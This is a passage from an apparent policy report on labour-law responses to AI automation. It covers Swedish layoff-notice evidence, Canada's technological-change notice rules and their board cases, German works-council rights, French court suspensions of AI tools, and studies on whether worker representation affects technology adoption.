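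An extra month of notice shortened time out of work by 0.6 months and raised the wage in the next job by 1.7 percent. An extra 30,000 kronor of severance, about a month's salary, lengthened time out of work by 1.5 months and had no effect on wages. Severance may let people wait longer before taking a job, without the wait getting them better offers.

The severance result is less secure than the notice result. Coworkers' ages predict severance only moderately well (the F-statistic is 8, below the usual threshold of 10), and layoffs that include many older people may differ in other ways. Cederlöf and colleagues cite an Austrian study in which two months' severance delayed new jobs by only ten days. They suggest their own larger figure reflects who accepts severance offers in Sweden, since people who expect little from looking for a new job while still employed have the most reason to take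 the money.

Notice seems to help partly because people search for work more effectively while they still have a job. Each extra month of notice reduced contact with employment service caseworkers by about 9 percent, yet people found work just as fast and at higher pay. Across three methods, the same amount of searching was 12 to 29 percent more likely to lead to a job when the person was still employed.

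### The cost of notice

It is hard to measure how productive people are after they learn they are losing their jobs. Cederlöf and colleagues compared revenue per worker at firms that had laid off similar shares of their staff but owed them different lengths of notice. Because firms can influence how long people stay, the researchers also ran the comparison using notice lengths predicted from the last-in-first-out rule and workers' age and tenure. The first comparison implies that productivity falls by about 28 percent during notice, and the second implies 46 percent. The researchers use the average, 37 percent.

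They then weighed the gains against the losses, leaving out severance because it only moves money from the firm to the worker.

| Effect of the longer notice period | Months of pay per laid-off worker |
|---|---|
| Higher earnings, excluding severance | +1.16 |
| Lower productivity during notice (0.37 × 1.32 extra months) | −0.49 |
| Delayed layoffs (0.29 × 1.32 extra months) | −0.38 |
| Net gain | +0.29 |

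The net gain has a standard error of 0.35, so the true figure could easily be zero or negative. If productivity falls by 46 percent instead of 37, the gain is only 0.17. Cederlöf and colleagues say that the gains "seem to outweigh" the losses, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. The evidence of a gain looks somewhat stronger for the public finances, which gain about 0.41 months' pay per worker through higher taxes and lower unemployment benefits, with a standard error of 0.24.

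The balance between the benefits of longer notice and the lost productivity will also vary by industry. According to Stockholm University's *Longer layoff notices boost job quality and cut unemployment, but hurt productivity*, the loss may be too costly in fast-growing industries, which may do better with severance.

### When many employers cut the same job

Workers gained mostly by finding a new job before the old one ended, which is harder when other employers are cutting the same kind of job. If every insurer in a city gives its claims handlers notice in the same quarter, one handler may take a job that another would have got, and a comparison at age 55 would count the gain but not the loss. The Swedish study doesn't measure how well early search works in those conditions. It also notes, as a limitation, that older workers with long tenure may gain more from notice than most people do.

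Notice periods are similarly limited in how much they can help with retraining, because they don't add training places. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which retraining places are scarce and AI eventually displaces the same number of workers however quickly firms adopt it. When the main phase of adoption takes 4.4 years instead of 14.6, the queue for retraining grows and the share of displaced workers who leave the labor force for good rises from 8 to 26 percent. These figures come from a calibrated model and depend heavily on the assumed number of places. Notice could still help some people retrain before the queue grows, provided that they can study while working.

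The model also suggests that delay has a benefit that offsets part of the loss. The Swedish calculation counts a loss of 0.29 months' pay for each month of delay because the worker could have been earning elsewhere. In a crowded job market, she might instead have been looking for work and making it harder for others to find jobs. Levy Yeyati estimates that one more job loss at the peak of the slower transition costs other people 1.29 years of average earnings, compared with 0.46 years if it happens five years later. Spread evenly over the five years, the difference is about 0.17 months' pay for each month of delay, although part of it comes only from discounting. Delay could therefore cost society perhaps half as much as the Swedish figure suggests.

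A layoff notice law can't warn people who miss out on a job because AI filled the opening. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market with about 250 jobs in which AI workers cost 70 percent of the human wage. AI reduced human employment by about 12 people. When the researchers made dismissals prohibitively expensive, employment still fell by 5 because AI filled openings that people would otherwise have taken. The people whom firms did dismiss had to compete with AI systems that applied for jobs several times as often as they did, though 94 percent found work again at some point. The exact numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions.

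Swedish workers also reacted before they knew whether they would lose their own jobs. In normal times, about 10 percent of employed people in the study were looking for work. The share rose after the employer's first report to the employment service, then jumped to about 30 percent once people got personal notice. A public filing about AI plans that names nobody resembles that first report, so it would probably prompt some workers to start looking, but fewer than personal notice would.

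### Whether notice slows automation

An employer facing a longer notice period might postpone automation, drop it, or bring it forward to get ahead of the rule. The Swedish study provides evidence only on delays to the layoff, not to the automation. In the appendix's model, if a job's productivity declines steadily, each extra month of required notice delays the layoff by α months and brings the announcement forward by the remaining 1 − α. With α at 0.37, workers would get notice about 19 days earlier and leave about 11 days later.

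Firms barely changed the timing of notice and instead kept people on longer. Cederlöf and colleagues think this is because firms lay people off in groups and would find it hard to tell the longest-serving staff first. A law meant to make firms announce automation earlier could likewise mostly delay departures. The study doesn't record whether new technology arrived later. Like the US survey, it covers only layoffs that went ahead, and it leaves out effects on hiring.

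The Swedish extension is unlikely to make many firms drop a plan to automate, because it costs them little. Even if a worker produced nothing during the extra 1.3 months, it would cost the employer less than two months' pay, including severance. An employer that expects AI to save a full salary every year would recover that within a couple of months. Overall restructuring costs can be far higher. Canton (2026), in *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen*, puts them at about 2.6 years' salary per affected worker in the Netherlands.

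Belgium provides the most direct evidence on how notice periods affect investment in technology. In 2014 it replaced separate notice rules for blue-collar and white-collar workers with a single scale. For a typical blue-collar worker with ten years' service under the new rules, notice rose from 42 days to 210, and the cost of dismissal at a salary of €40,000 from €6,000 to €30,000. *Firing costs and productivity* (Caggese, Guler and colleagues, 2022) compared firms that employed mostly blue-collar workers with similar firms that didn't. The blue-collar firms cut hiring by about 12 percent and, within three years, firing by 16 percent. They used more agency workers and longer hours, and their productivity fell by 5.6 percent relative to the other firms. They did not buy noticeably more machinery or software.

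That result counts against the idea that longer notice pushes firms to automate, but it was a fairly weak test. Years worked before 2014 still counted under the old rules, so the full increase would have taken a decade to take effect, and the data end in 2017. Company accounts would also miss much of today's AI, which firms often rent by subscription and record as a running cost.

Other studies look at employment protection more broadly, and they disagree. Canton (2026), in *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption*, finds that firms, especially large established ones, use less AI in countries with stricter dismissal rules. Each extra point on an OECD index of collective dismissal rules goes with a 9.5-point lower chance that a firm uses AI. Canton's explanation is that AI forces firms to reorganize their staff, which strict rules make expensive. The weak link for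 cloud computing fits this explanation, but the link is just as strong for digital security as for AI, even though digital security rarely requires layoffs. Some other difference between the countries may therefore explain both. Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2023) report a similar pattern for industrial robots in 19 Western countries, also only a correlation.

*Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption* (Manera and Uccioli, 2024) suggests the opposite. After five European countries made temporary contracts much easier to use, the share of innovating manufacturers that worked only on new production processes fell by about a third, and more of them introduced new products. Firms often adopt new processes to save on labor, so stricter rules may encourage automation. The US dismissal laws that Bena and colleagues studied did encourage it, but slowly. In an article from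 UBC Sauder, a Canadian business school, Bena describes firms redesigning factories over five or ten years to run with half the workforce. The Belgian data cover only four years after the reform, which may be too short to show such an effect.

Both effects could be real, because employment protection makes it more expensive to replace existing staff and riskier to hire new ones. A large employer might then delay an AI project that requires layoffs, while a growing one might buy software instead of hiring. Longer notice makes layoffs more expensive but doesn't add to the cost of leaving a vacancy unfilled, so its most likely effect on AI deployment is to shift some job cuts from layoffs to attrition.

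## Canada's notice of technological change to unions

Since the early 1970s, Canadian federal law has required unionized employers to give notice of new technology, whether or not they plan layoffs. This makes the law the closest long-running precedent for a rule on plans to replace workers with AI. A union that receives notice can also ask to reopen its contract before the technology arrives, a right the US WARN Act doesn't provide. But unions almost never used this right successfully in the law's first dozen years or so, the only period for which anyone seems to have counted the cases.

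### From the railways to the Labour Code

The law grew out of a 1964 railway dispute. Steam locomotives needed servicing about every 125 miles, but diesels could run for up to 6,000 miles with little more than refuelling. That September, Canadian National Railway told its union that crews would soon run straight through Nakina, an Ontario terminal where 91 employees lived. The plan would eventually eliminate 50 jobs there. On the weekend before it began, as many as 3,000 railway workers protested by booking off as unfit for duty.

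An inquiry found that this was an illegal strike. Mitchell explains in *The Problem Posed by Technological Change to Industrial Relations* that, while a contract was in force, Canadian unions couldn't make an employer bargain over anything new and, except in Saskatchewan, couldn't strike. An employer could therefore sign a contract and then reveal a plan that undercut it.

Justice Samuel Freedman, who led the inquiry, accepted in his 1965 report that the railway's plan made economic sense and was legal. But he recommended changing the law so that the railway would have to bargain over such plans, because management had known about them while negotiating and the union hadn't. Howard's thesis on the railways, *Technological Change and the Adjustment Process*, credits the report with prompting a surge of agreements on technological change.

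Parliament legislated on technological change in 1972, and Manitoba, Saskatchewan and British Columbia soon followed. Mitchell, who directed legislative research at the federal Department of Labour, reports that employers severely criticized the federal bill. Unions supported it without much enthusiasm because it defined technological change narrowly.

### What the Code requires

Under the *Canada Labour Code* (1985), a technological change occurs when an employer both introduces equipment or material "of a different nature or kind" from what it used before and changes how it operates as a direct result.

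An employer with a union contract must give the union 120 days' written notice of a technological change that is likely to affect the job security or terms of employment of a "significant number" of the employees under that contract. The notice must describe the change, its date, the approximate number and type of employees it will affect, and what it will do to their jobs. If the union asks, the employer must also supply a detailed description, the names of the people likely to be affected first, and its reasons for the change.

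The duty to notify doesn't depend on layoffs, so it can apply when a firm uses AI to change workers' pay, hours or tasks. Whether it applies is less clear when the firm leaves vacancies unfilled and the remaining staff keep the same terms.

The union has 30 days from receiving notice to ask the Canada Industrial Relations Board, the federal labor tribunal, for permission to reopen the contract. The board can grant it if the change is likely to affect a significant number of employees "substantially and adversely". Once the union applies, the employer can't go ahead with the change until the board refuses, the two sides reach a deal, or they complete the steps the Canada Labour Code requires before a strike or lockout.

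Conciliation can last 60 days and is followed by a 21-day cooling-off period, according to the Labour Program's federal consultation paper *Building Canada Strong for All* (2026). Suppose an employer gives notice of a change planned for day 120, the union applies on day 30, and the board grants permission on day 75. If conciliation starts on day 95 and fails after the full 60 days, the cooling-off period ends on day 176. The employer can then introduce the technology without a deal, eight weeks later than planned, though it may face a strike.

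If the employer gives no notice, the union can complain within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about the failure. The board can then halt the change for up to 120 days, reinstate displaced workers with back pay, and open bargaining.

### The provincial versions

The original Manitoba and Saskatchewan laws resembled the federal one. British Columbia's has changed considerably. The table gives the current federal and British Columbia rules, and the Manitoba and Saskatchewan rules as Peirce (1987) described them in *Collective Bargaining Over Technological Change in Canada*.

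| Law | Change covered | Notice | "Significant number" | What the union gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | New equipment or material that alters the work | 120 days | Not defined in the Code | Bargaining, if the board permits it |
| Manitoba (1987) | Similar to federal | 90 days | Not defined | Bargaining; arbitration of disputes over notice |
| Saskatchewan (1987) | Similar to federal | 90 days | 20 percent of staff at firms with more than 30 employees | Bargaining, unless the board excuses the employer |
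| British Columbia | Any change, technological or not | 60 days | Not defined | Talks on an adjustment plan |

British Columbia's earlier law, in force when Peirce wrote, was the strongest of the four. It required every contract to include a way of settling disputes over technological change, and an arbitration board could order remedies for the workers affected. The current law applies to more kinds of change but gives unions weaker rights. The BC Labour Relations Board's *Labour adjustment plans* describes a duty that covers any change affecting the terms or security of employment of a significant number of employees, so it doesn't matter whether software counts as equipment. But Mondaq's *To bargain or not to bargain* explains that after giving notice, the employer only has to meet the union in good faith and try to develop a plan.

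Saskatchewan's law now covers organizational as well as technological change. In a 2019 case described in MLT Aikins' *Saskatchewan Labour Relations Board*, Signal Industries closed its Regina plant on schedule, 86 days after the union gave notice to bargain. Talks over an adjustment plan had failed, but the company hadn't notified the minister, and the board found that the company had committed an unfair labor practice. According to MLT Aikins, the board also made clear that an employer doesn't have to start negotiating before it decides on a change. Management may therefore have settled on the change by the time the union can bargain over what happens to the workers.

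### What the labor boards decided

Peirce counted the applications unions had made to labor boards by the mid-1980s. The federal board had received about 25 and accepted one. Saskatchewan's had received 17 and accepted none, and Manitoba's had never received any. British Columbia's board resolved four of nine in the union's favor. In total, unions succeeded in five of about 50 applications. At the time, according to a survey Peirce cites, 80 percent of unionized workplaces had introduced new technology within five years.

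The one federal success involved a grain terminal at Prince Rupert, British Columbia. Workers at the old terminal tracked the contents of each bin on a blackboard, while computers ran almost everything at its replacement, which needed nearly three-quarters fewer workers. The board agreed that this was a technological change but didn't require the employer to give any further notice, so Peirce concludes that the union gained nothing tangible.

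The Manitoba Pool Elevators case of 1985, also before the federal board, is more relevant to AI. The company computerized its record-keeping and laid off more than half of its clerical group. The board accepted that this was a technological change, but it measured the layoffs against all the employees under the contract, not just the clerical staff. The layoffs affected about 4 percent of those employees, which the board didn't consider significant.

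The choice of comparison can affect whether an employer must give notice. Suppose a contract covers 1,500 people, including a 60-person claims department that the employer replaces entirely with AI. All 60 lose their jobs, but they are only 4 percent of the people under the contract. The US WARN Act's rule on closing a unit could require notice. On the board's reasoning, the Canadian rule might not, even though it was written for technological change.

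Notice requirements can also fail to cover software changes. The post office had started assigning dummy codes to mail without postal codes, which let machines take over one stage of hand sorting. In a 1985 arbitration, the union argued that its contract entitled it to 120 days' notice. The arbitrator disagreed because the post office had mostly reprogrammed machines it already owned. In 1983, another arbitrator had ruled that new software at the University of Toronto's library, followed by six layoffs, wasn't a technological change either.

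Both rulings interpreted contracts, not the Code, and a third arbitrator read the post office's clause more broadly. But the post office's contract defined technological change much as the Code does. An employer that rents an AI model and runs it on existing computers could argue that it has introduced no new equipment. A board might count software as "material", but no published decision appears to have settled this for AI.

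### Ways around the duty

Employers and unions can also agree to opt out. The federal notice and bargaining rules don't apply if the contract has its own procedure for negotiating and finally settling disputes over technology during its term. They also don't apply if the contract explicitly excludes them and includes some help for affected workers, though the Code doesn't specify how much. The federal board's chairman at the time thought opt-outs were one reason the board had so few cases.

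Opting out can leave workers better off if the contract is good. Peirce describes a 1978 agreement at B.C. Telephone that protected the jobs of staff with two or more years' seniority and created a joint committee on technology, whose neutral chair could settle disputes. A union with less bargaining power might get only a vague promise of retraining.

A third exemption encourages early disclosure. When a contract is up for renewal, an employer that gives the union written notice of a change before the old contract expires doesn't have to reopen the new contract over that change later. The union can then bargain over the technology along with everything else in the renewal talks, when it can eventually strike. This is close to what Freedman wanted, but it works only if the employer has a plan by then, and AI products change so quickly that many employers with multi-year contracts won't have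 one.

Employers can also dispute the cause of job losses. In a 1975 arbitration, a chemical company had laid off an employee after replacing a computer terminal, creating a secretarial pool and rearranging other jobs. The arbitrators held that the contract's protections applied only if technology was the primary cause. British Columbia's board was more skeptical in 1983, when a pulp company said it had closed a mill for economic reasons. The board pointed out that employers make most technological changes for economic reasons.

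The same argument continues today. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Is Canadian labour ready for the AI invasion*, telecom companies won't attribute job losses to technological change and instead cite new customer service models and operational efficiencies. In the US survey described earlier, by contrast, most hiring managers admitted playing up AI. Incentives could explain the difference, since an American manager who credits AI may impress investors, while a Canadian one may have to bargain with a union. Attaching more consequences to disclosure could therefore make employers less honest about automation.

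Goldblatt Partners' *WSIB failed to give proper notice of organizational changes* describes an Ontario case in which managers testified that they hadn't notified the union of a reorganization because they were concerned it would try to negotiate more protection for the affected staff. The union won its grievance, which relied on its contract rather than a notice statute.

Many employers were never subject to the rule. The federal Code covers about 1.06 million workers, in industries such as rail, airlines and telecommunications, and its technology provisions apply only to those with a union contract. When Peirce wrote, only about 40 percent of Canada's paid nonfarm workers had a union. Federally regulated employers that dismiss a large group must also state the reason in their notice, according to HR Insider's *Group termination requirements*. That rule covers nonunion staff too, but it applies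 to dismissals, not to the technology behind them.

### Whether the rule changed anything

No study appears to have measured whether the Canadian rules slowed the adoption of technology, saved jobs or helped displaced workers. A difference-in-differences comparison would have been possible, because four jurisdictions adopted the rules at about the same time and the others didn't.

Peirce examined what unions won in their contracts. Among contracts covering at least 500 workers, the share that required advance notice of new technology rose only slightly, from 27.4 percent in 1972 to 28.5 percent in 1978. It reached 37.7 percent by 1985, but much of the growth in technology clauses came after 1978, which suggests that unemployment or faster technological change mattered more than the law.

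Regional differences also provide little evidence that technological change laws made notice clauses more common. Among jurisdictions with such laws, the clauses appeared in 65 percent of large contracts in Manitoba, 54 percent in British Columbia, 52 percent in the federal sector and 28 percent in Saskatchewan. Newfoundland and Nova Scotia, which had no such law, had 53 and 52 percent. Peirce found that the strength of the local union movement predicted technology clauses better than legislation did.

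However, these figures are weak evidence about the law's effect. Unions that already have a legal right to notice have less need for a clause repeating it, but employers that want to opt out have a reason to offer one, and the two effects could cancel out. The national figures also include provinces that never passed a law.

The small number of board cases is just as hard to interpret. Employers may have given notice and settled with their unions privately, without a board hearing about it. In the survey Peirce cites, 46 percent of unionized workplaces had negotiated over new technology, and unions that asked for a notice clause got it in 19 of 31 cases. Researchers can study WARN filings in the US, but they can't count Canada's notices because employers send them to the union and not to a public agency.

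Still, the rule probably had little effect on which technologies employers adopted. The main risk to employers was delay, and those who knew that the federal board had sided with a union only once in about 25 attempts had little reason to fear it. Any benefit to workers more likely came from the bargaining that notice made possible, and so depended on their union's strength.

### Proposals to apply it to AI

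The federal approach has changed little since the 1970s, although Parliament lengthened the notice period from 90 to 120 days in 1984. In its 2026 consultation, the Labour Program asked how to improve training for workers affected by AI and automation but didn't propose changing the notice rules.

In its *Submission to Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), CUPE, the country's largest union, asked the government to make employers negotiate training and retraining whenever technological change, including AI, will eliminate or restructure jobs. Depending on the wording, this could let unions bargain over training without asking the board's permission. Naming AI in the law would also help resolve the argument over software, though employers could still dispute what counts as a significant number of employees.

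Blair (2025) proposes similar rules for Ontario in a prize-winning student essay, *(Organized) work and Industry 4.0*, with mandatory bargaining over technology unless a contract provides otherwise. That exception would repeat one of the federal law's main weaknesses.

Some unions are seeking protection through their contracts instead. Unifor has negotiated a joint committee at the telecom company Bell to review the introduction of AI, along with stronger clauses on technological change. *Artificial intelligence*, published by PIPSC, a union of federal professionals, calls for contracts that guarantee advance notice of AI-driven changes. A contract can define AI more clearly than a 1970s statute does, but it protects only the workers it covers.

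## Works councils in Europe and the introduction of new technology

European employers usually have to consult employee representatives before they introduce technology that changes how people work. French judges have enforced this duty by suspending AI tools. These suspensions are the clearest evidence so far that a disclosure rule can delay AI deployment. It is much less clear whether consultation changes what employers eventually deploy, and survey findings conflict on whether workplaces with employee representatives use more technology or less.

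### Information, consultation and co-determination

Works councils' rights over new technology come in three strengths. Co-determination comes closest to a right to block.

| Right | What the employer must do | If the council objects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Provide the facts in time for the council to study them | The employer can go ahead | High-risk AI systems, under the EU's AI Act |
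| Consultation | Also discuss the plan and respond to the council's opinion | The employer can go ahead after the consultation | New technology in France |
| Co-determination | Reach an agreement with the council | The employer must wait for an agreement or a binding decision | Monitoring systems in Germany |

The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC* (2002) sets minimum requirements for informing and consulting employees. Each member state applies it either to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. Employers must inform employee representatives about the company's activities and finances, but they don't have to consult them on those subjects. They must both inform and consult them about how employment is likely to develop, especially if jobs are at risk, and about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organized. The two sides must try to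 agree on those decisions, but the employer doesn't have to reach an agreement.

The directive doesn't mention technology, but it covers the likely development of employment, so it should apply to a plan to let AI take over the work of people who leave. The US WARN Act would not cover such a plan. The directive does have a large exception, since member states must let employers withhold information whose disclosure would seriously harm the business.

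The AI Act adds only a right to information. Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) explains that an employer must inform the works council before using a high-risk AI system at work. The high-risk category includes software for hiring and evaluating staff. It doesn't depend on how many jobs a system replaces, so a system that takes over a company's bookkeeping could fall outside it. The law firm Freshfields notes that the act leaves national consultation duties in place.

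### Germany's graded rights

Germany's Works Constitution Act, the *BetrVG*, combines all three kinds of right. Under section 90, an employer must inform the works council in due time of plans for technical equipment, jobs and working procedures, "including the use of artificial intelligence". It must then discuss the effects on employees with the council early enough for the council's objections to influence the plan. The council can call in an expert whenever it has to assess AI, without showing that it needs one. The council can't veto the plan under section 90, and an employer that fails to inform it risks a fine of at most €10,000.

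Section 87 gives the council much more power over technology that monitors employees' behavior or performance. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, an independent chair breaks ties, and the employer pays the committee's costs. The council can therefore delay a system and win limits on its use, but it doesn't have the final say.

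Covington describes this right as covering AI systems that can monitor staff, whatever the employer bought them for. Many office tools record what their users do, so the right probably applies to a lot of ordinary AI software. It is less suited to AI that replaces staff, because a system that handles claims by itself may have no employees to monitor, and the council would then have only its weaker rights.

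Sections 111 and 112 cover major changes at companies with more than 20 employees, including the closure of an important department and the introduction of "entirely new work methods". The employer must consult the council on any such change that could seriously harm the workforce or a large part of it. The employer and the council then negotiate over the change and over a social plan, which compensates workers for their losses. The conciliation committee can only mediate on the change, but it can impose a social plan. If an employer goes ahead without trying to reach an agreement on the change, the workers it dismisses can sue for compensation.

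The rules on social plans give employers a reason not to mention AI. Suppose an insurer with 1,000 employees at one site dismisses the 60 people in its claims department. If the insurer is only cutting staff, the works council can force a social plan only if at least 10 percent of the employees, or 100 people, lose their jobs. That threshold doesn't apply if the insurer is also introducing entirely new work methods. The council would therefore want to show that AI was behind the dismissals, and the insurer would do better to call them ordinary cost cutting. Canadian telecom companies face a similar incentive, since blaming technology for job cuts can give the union a chance to bargain.

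German law also covers job cuts through attrition. Section 92 requires employers to inform the council about present and future staffing needs and to discuss with it how to avoid hardship. A decision to let AI replace people as they retire should fall under this rule, though again the council has no veto and the maximum fine is €10,000. The council has more say over retraining. If a change leaves employees without the skills their jobs require, section 97 gives the council co-determination over their training, and the conciliation committee can impose a program.

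These rights apply only where employees have elected a works council. According to heise online's *Digitalization & AI*, the Federal Council, which represents Germany's states, has called for works councils to have more say over AI and employee data.

### How French courts came to suspend AI tools

The French works council is the social and economic committee, or CSE. Companies with at least 50 employees must consult theirs on new technologies, on measures that affect the size or structure of the workforce, and on major changes to working conditions. The CSE only gives an opinion, but Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) explains that an employer can't implement a project until the consultation ends. The consultation can delay a project by one month, or by two if the CSE uses an expert, according to Mondaq's *Employers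 anticipate the need for prior consultation*.

French law also has a test for when an idea becomes a plan, a common point of dispute under such rules. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, in its *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025), explained that a company must consult before its management takes any position firm enough to affect how the company runs. This applies even if details are undecided, as long as settling them later wouldn't reopen the decision. If management makes a series of decisions, it must consult before each one.

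Since February 2025, courts have applied these rules to AI in at least six cases. The first five rulings came from interim proceedings, in which a judge can stop an obvious breach of the law without a full trial.

| Ruling | Technology | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, February 2025 | Several AI applications | Suspended | The "pilot" was already a first rollout |
| Créteil, July 2025 | Generative AI at a press group | Suspended | AI was likely to affect working conditions |
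| Paris, September 2025 | Generative AI platform at France Télévisions | Suspended | The CSE had never been consulted on it |
| Same ruling | New version of a staff chatbot | Allowed | It updated a tool on which the CSE had given an opinion |
| Nanterre, January 2026 | Two skills-management tools | Suspended | They would affect all staff and their annual reviews |
| Paris, February 2026 | Microsoft's Copilot 365 | Allowed | It was not a major change, and was still on trial |
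| Paris Court of Appeal, May 2026 | ChatGPT and an editorial assistant | Suspended | They were new to the company |

The first dispute began in January 2024, when a company told its CSE that it planned to introduce new AI applications. CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA* describes how the CSE repeatedly asked for a consultation, while the company said it only had to provide information. The CSE sued in June, and the company opened a consultation in September. In November the CSE went back to court, arguing that the company had put the tools into use without waiting for the CSE's opinion. The company replied that it was only testing the tools. The court disagreed and suspended their use until the consultation was over.

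France Télévisions, the public broadcaster, had given about 800 people access to its MedIAGen platform in 2024 and planned to extend it to all staff. Users could access commercial AI models through it and build assistants to automate everyday tasks. The company argued that employees were free not to use the platform and that some had already been using such models on their own. The judge acknowledged that nobody yet knew exactly how the platform would affect jobs. She still required a consultation, because the law covers any new technology that could affect workers and the company had promised greater efficiency in its documents. The broadcaster had 15 days to comply, after which it would owe €1,500 a day.

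The same judge let France Télévisions keep the new version of Raiponse, a chatbot that answers staff questions about human resources. Although the new version ran on a large language model and the old one did not, the CSE had given its opinion on the original in 2022, and the judge saw no new functions likely to affect workers. This reasoning could create a loophole, because software companies often add AI to existing products. An upgrade that let a chatbot take over people's jobs should still require a new consultation, but the CSE would have to notice the change and prove it.

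A later ruling narrowed that loophole. CS Group, a software company, wanted to replace a tool that employees in two business units used to record their skills and produce résumés. It argued that the old tool already used AI. In its *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre agreed and found that the new tools added little to what the old one could do. The court still suspended the new tools because CS Group planned to extend them to all employees and use the data in annual reviews, job assignments and training decisions.

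The courts haven't settled how far the duty to consult goes. In the Copilot case, described in CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*, the judge thought a consultation during the trial phase would have been premature, whereas the first Nanterre ruling had treated a pilot as a rollout. The rulings may differ because the companies had reached different stages of deployment. The CSE in the Copilot case had also relied on the rule about major changes to working conditions rather than the one about new technology. Three months later, the Paris Court of Appeal read the new technology rule broadly. Flichy Grangé reports that the court required a consultation even though the tools were common elsewhere and some employees had already used AI on their own initiative.

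Employers' lawyers object that judges are ordering consultations on a mere suspicion of harm. Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor writing in CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, argues that a CSE should have to point to a foreseeable risk, especially when hundreds of people have used a tool for months and any effects should have begun to show. He adds that a late consultation makes sense only if the company can still change the tool in response. The second point seems stronger than the first, because requiring proof of harm in advance would defeat the purpose of consulting early, when the employer usually has most of the evidence.

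### What happened after the rulings

These orders clearly delayed deployment, but the companies' refusal to consult accounts for much of the delay. CS Group's CSE asked for a consultation on September 17, 2025. If the company had agreed that day, it could have finished the consultation by mid-October, or by mid-November with an expert. It refused, and paused the rollout when the dispute went to court. At the end of January, more than four months after the request, it had not begun the consultation.

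For a large employer, the financial penalties probably matter less than losing the use of a tool for several months. CS Group would have owed up to €45,000 (€500 a day for at most 90 days) for failing to open a consultation, and the same again for failing to suspend the tools. France Télévisions risked about €270,000 over six months for not consulting. The judge refused to award damages to the company's CSE, partly because the company had at least informed it of the rollout.

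It is much harder to find out whether any company changed its plans. The rulings order a procedure, and neither they nor the legal commentaries on them report what the CSEs recommended or whether the employers acted on it. There is a faint sign of a change in practice at France Télévisions. SUD FTV's *Compte rendu CNT 5 mai 2026* (2026), a union's minutes of a meeting there, mentions that management was saving its full report on some AI tests in video production for a consultation of the central CSE later that month. The minutes don't report what became of MedIAGen.

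Other unions are now making the same argument before going to court. On September 30, 2026, the managers' union at RATP, the Paris transport operator, filed a formal alert accusing the company of deploying AI without consulting staff representatives. ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026) reports that management had five working days to meet the union. Workplace elections were due three weeks later, which gave the union another reason to raise the issue publicly.

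The court cases are a poor guide to how employers generally behave. A company that consults without a dispute doesn't end up in court, and neither does one that ignores the rule when nobody objects. Most of the disputed tools assisted employees instead of replacing them. France Télévisions' CSE cited a study predicting job losses in broadcasting, but no judge had to decide whether AI had eliminated a job, which made the cases easier to win than a dispute over the cause of a layoff.

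### Whether representation reduces adoption

A delay of a month or two needn't reduce how much technology a company eventually uses. Consultation could help, if employees point out problems or cooperate more readily with a change they have discussed. But it could discourage investment, particularly if employers had to repeat it for every new version of a fast-changing product. A company that upgraded four times a year and waited a month each time would spend a third of the year waiting. Exempting minor updates, as the judge did for the staff chatbot, avoids most of this delay.

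The largest survey, covering more than 20,000 European workplaces, found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use advanced technologies (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, 2023). An earlier version, *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020), found the same for robots across 28 countries. *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice* (2022), by the same researchers, also linked representation to more training and more changes in production processes, and found no evidence of job losses.

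These correlations are from a single point in time and could arise even if representatives had no influence. In an invented example, 30 percent of large plants and 10 percent of small ones use robots, whether or not they have a works council. Of 100 large plants, 80 have a council, compared with 20 of 100 small ones. Robots are then used in 26 of the 100 plants with a council (24 large and 2 small) and 14 of the 100 without one, entirely because plants with a council are more often large.

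Researchers can adjust for size and other things they measure, which is why Belloc and colleagues call their robot results "conditional correlations". They can't easily adjust for management quality, or for the possibility that employees organize because they expect automation. The survey is good evidence that representation and advanced technology can coexist, but weak evidence that one leads to the other.

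German studies are less favorable. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2018), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, combined a 2016 survey of workplaces with official records on their employees and data on how physically demanding each occupation is. Workplaces with a works council had significantly less digital technology. But where many employees did physically demanding work, councils seemed to encourage its use. A council may welcome machines that spare people heavy lifting and be warier of software that does office work. If so, generative AI, which mostly affects office jobs, might meet more resistance than robots did.

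Stettes's *Areas of conflict and the role of works councils* uses a later survey of German companies, conducted in 2022 by the German Economic Institute, a research body close to employers. Companies with and without employee representation used about the same number of digital technologies. But the number of technologies is a crude measure, because a company that gives one team a new tool counts the same as one that reorganizes every department around it.

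The three surveys cover different countries, years and technologies, so their findings could all be right. None supports the claim that representation greatly reduces adoption everywhere, but they can't rule out a moderate reduction in some workplaces. All three predate the widespread use of generative AI at work.

Finland provides better evidence on cause and effect, though for a different kind of right. In 1991 it gave employees of firms with at least 150 workers the right to representation on company boards or advisory councils. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) used a difference-in-differences design and found that the law raised output per worker, had no effect on how many people quit, and at most slightly improved other aspects of job quality. Firms also dismissed fewer people during the recession that followed.

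Harju and colleagues' most relevant result for technology, from an earlier version of the study, is that the law slightly increased firms' capital relative to labor. If representatives had blocked investment, we would expect a decrease. But capital includes buildings and ordinary machinery as well as labor-saving technology. A 2008 law that introduced shop-floor representation, which is closer to a works council, had similarly limited effects.

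The averages may understate the effect of representation in firms that have it. VoxEU's *Worker representation worker welfare and firm performance* reports that workers took seats on the board in about 15 percent of covered firms and negotiated another arrangement, such as regular meetings with management, in 40 percent. The other 45 percent had neither, mostly because employers resisted. If the law affected only the 55 percent of firms that set something up, its effect there was about 1.8 times the average (1 ÷ 0.55), which would still be fairly small if the average is small.

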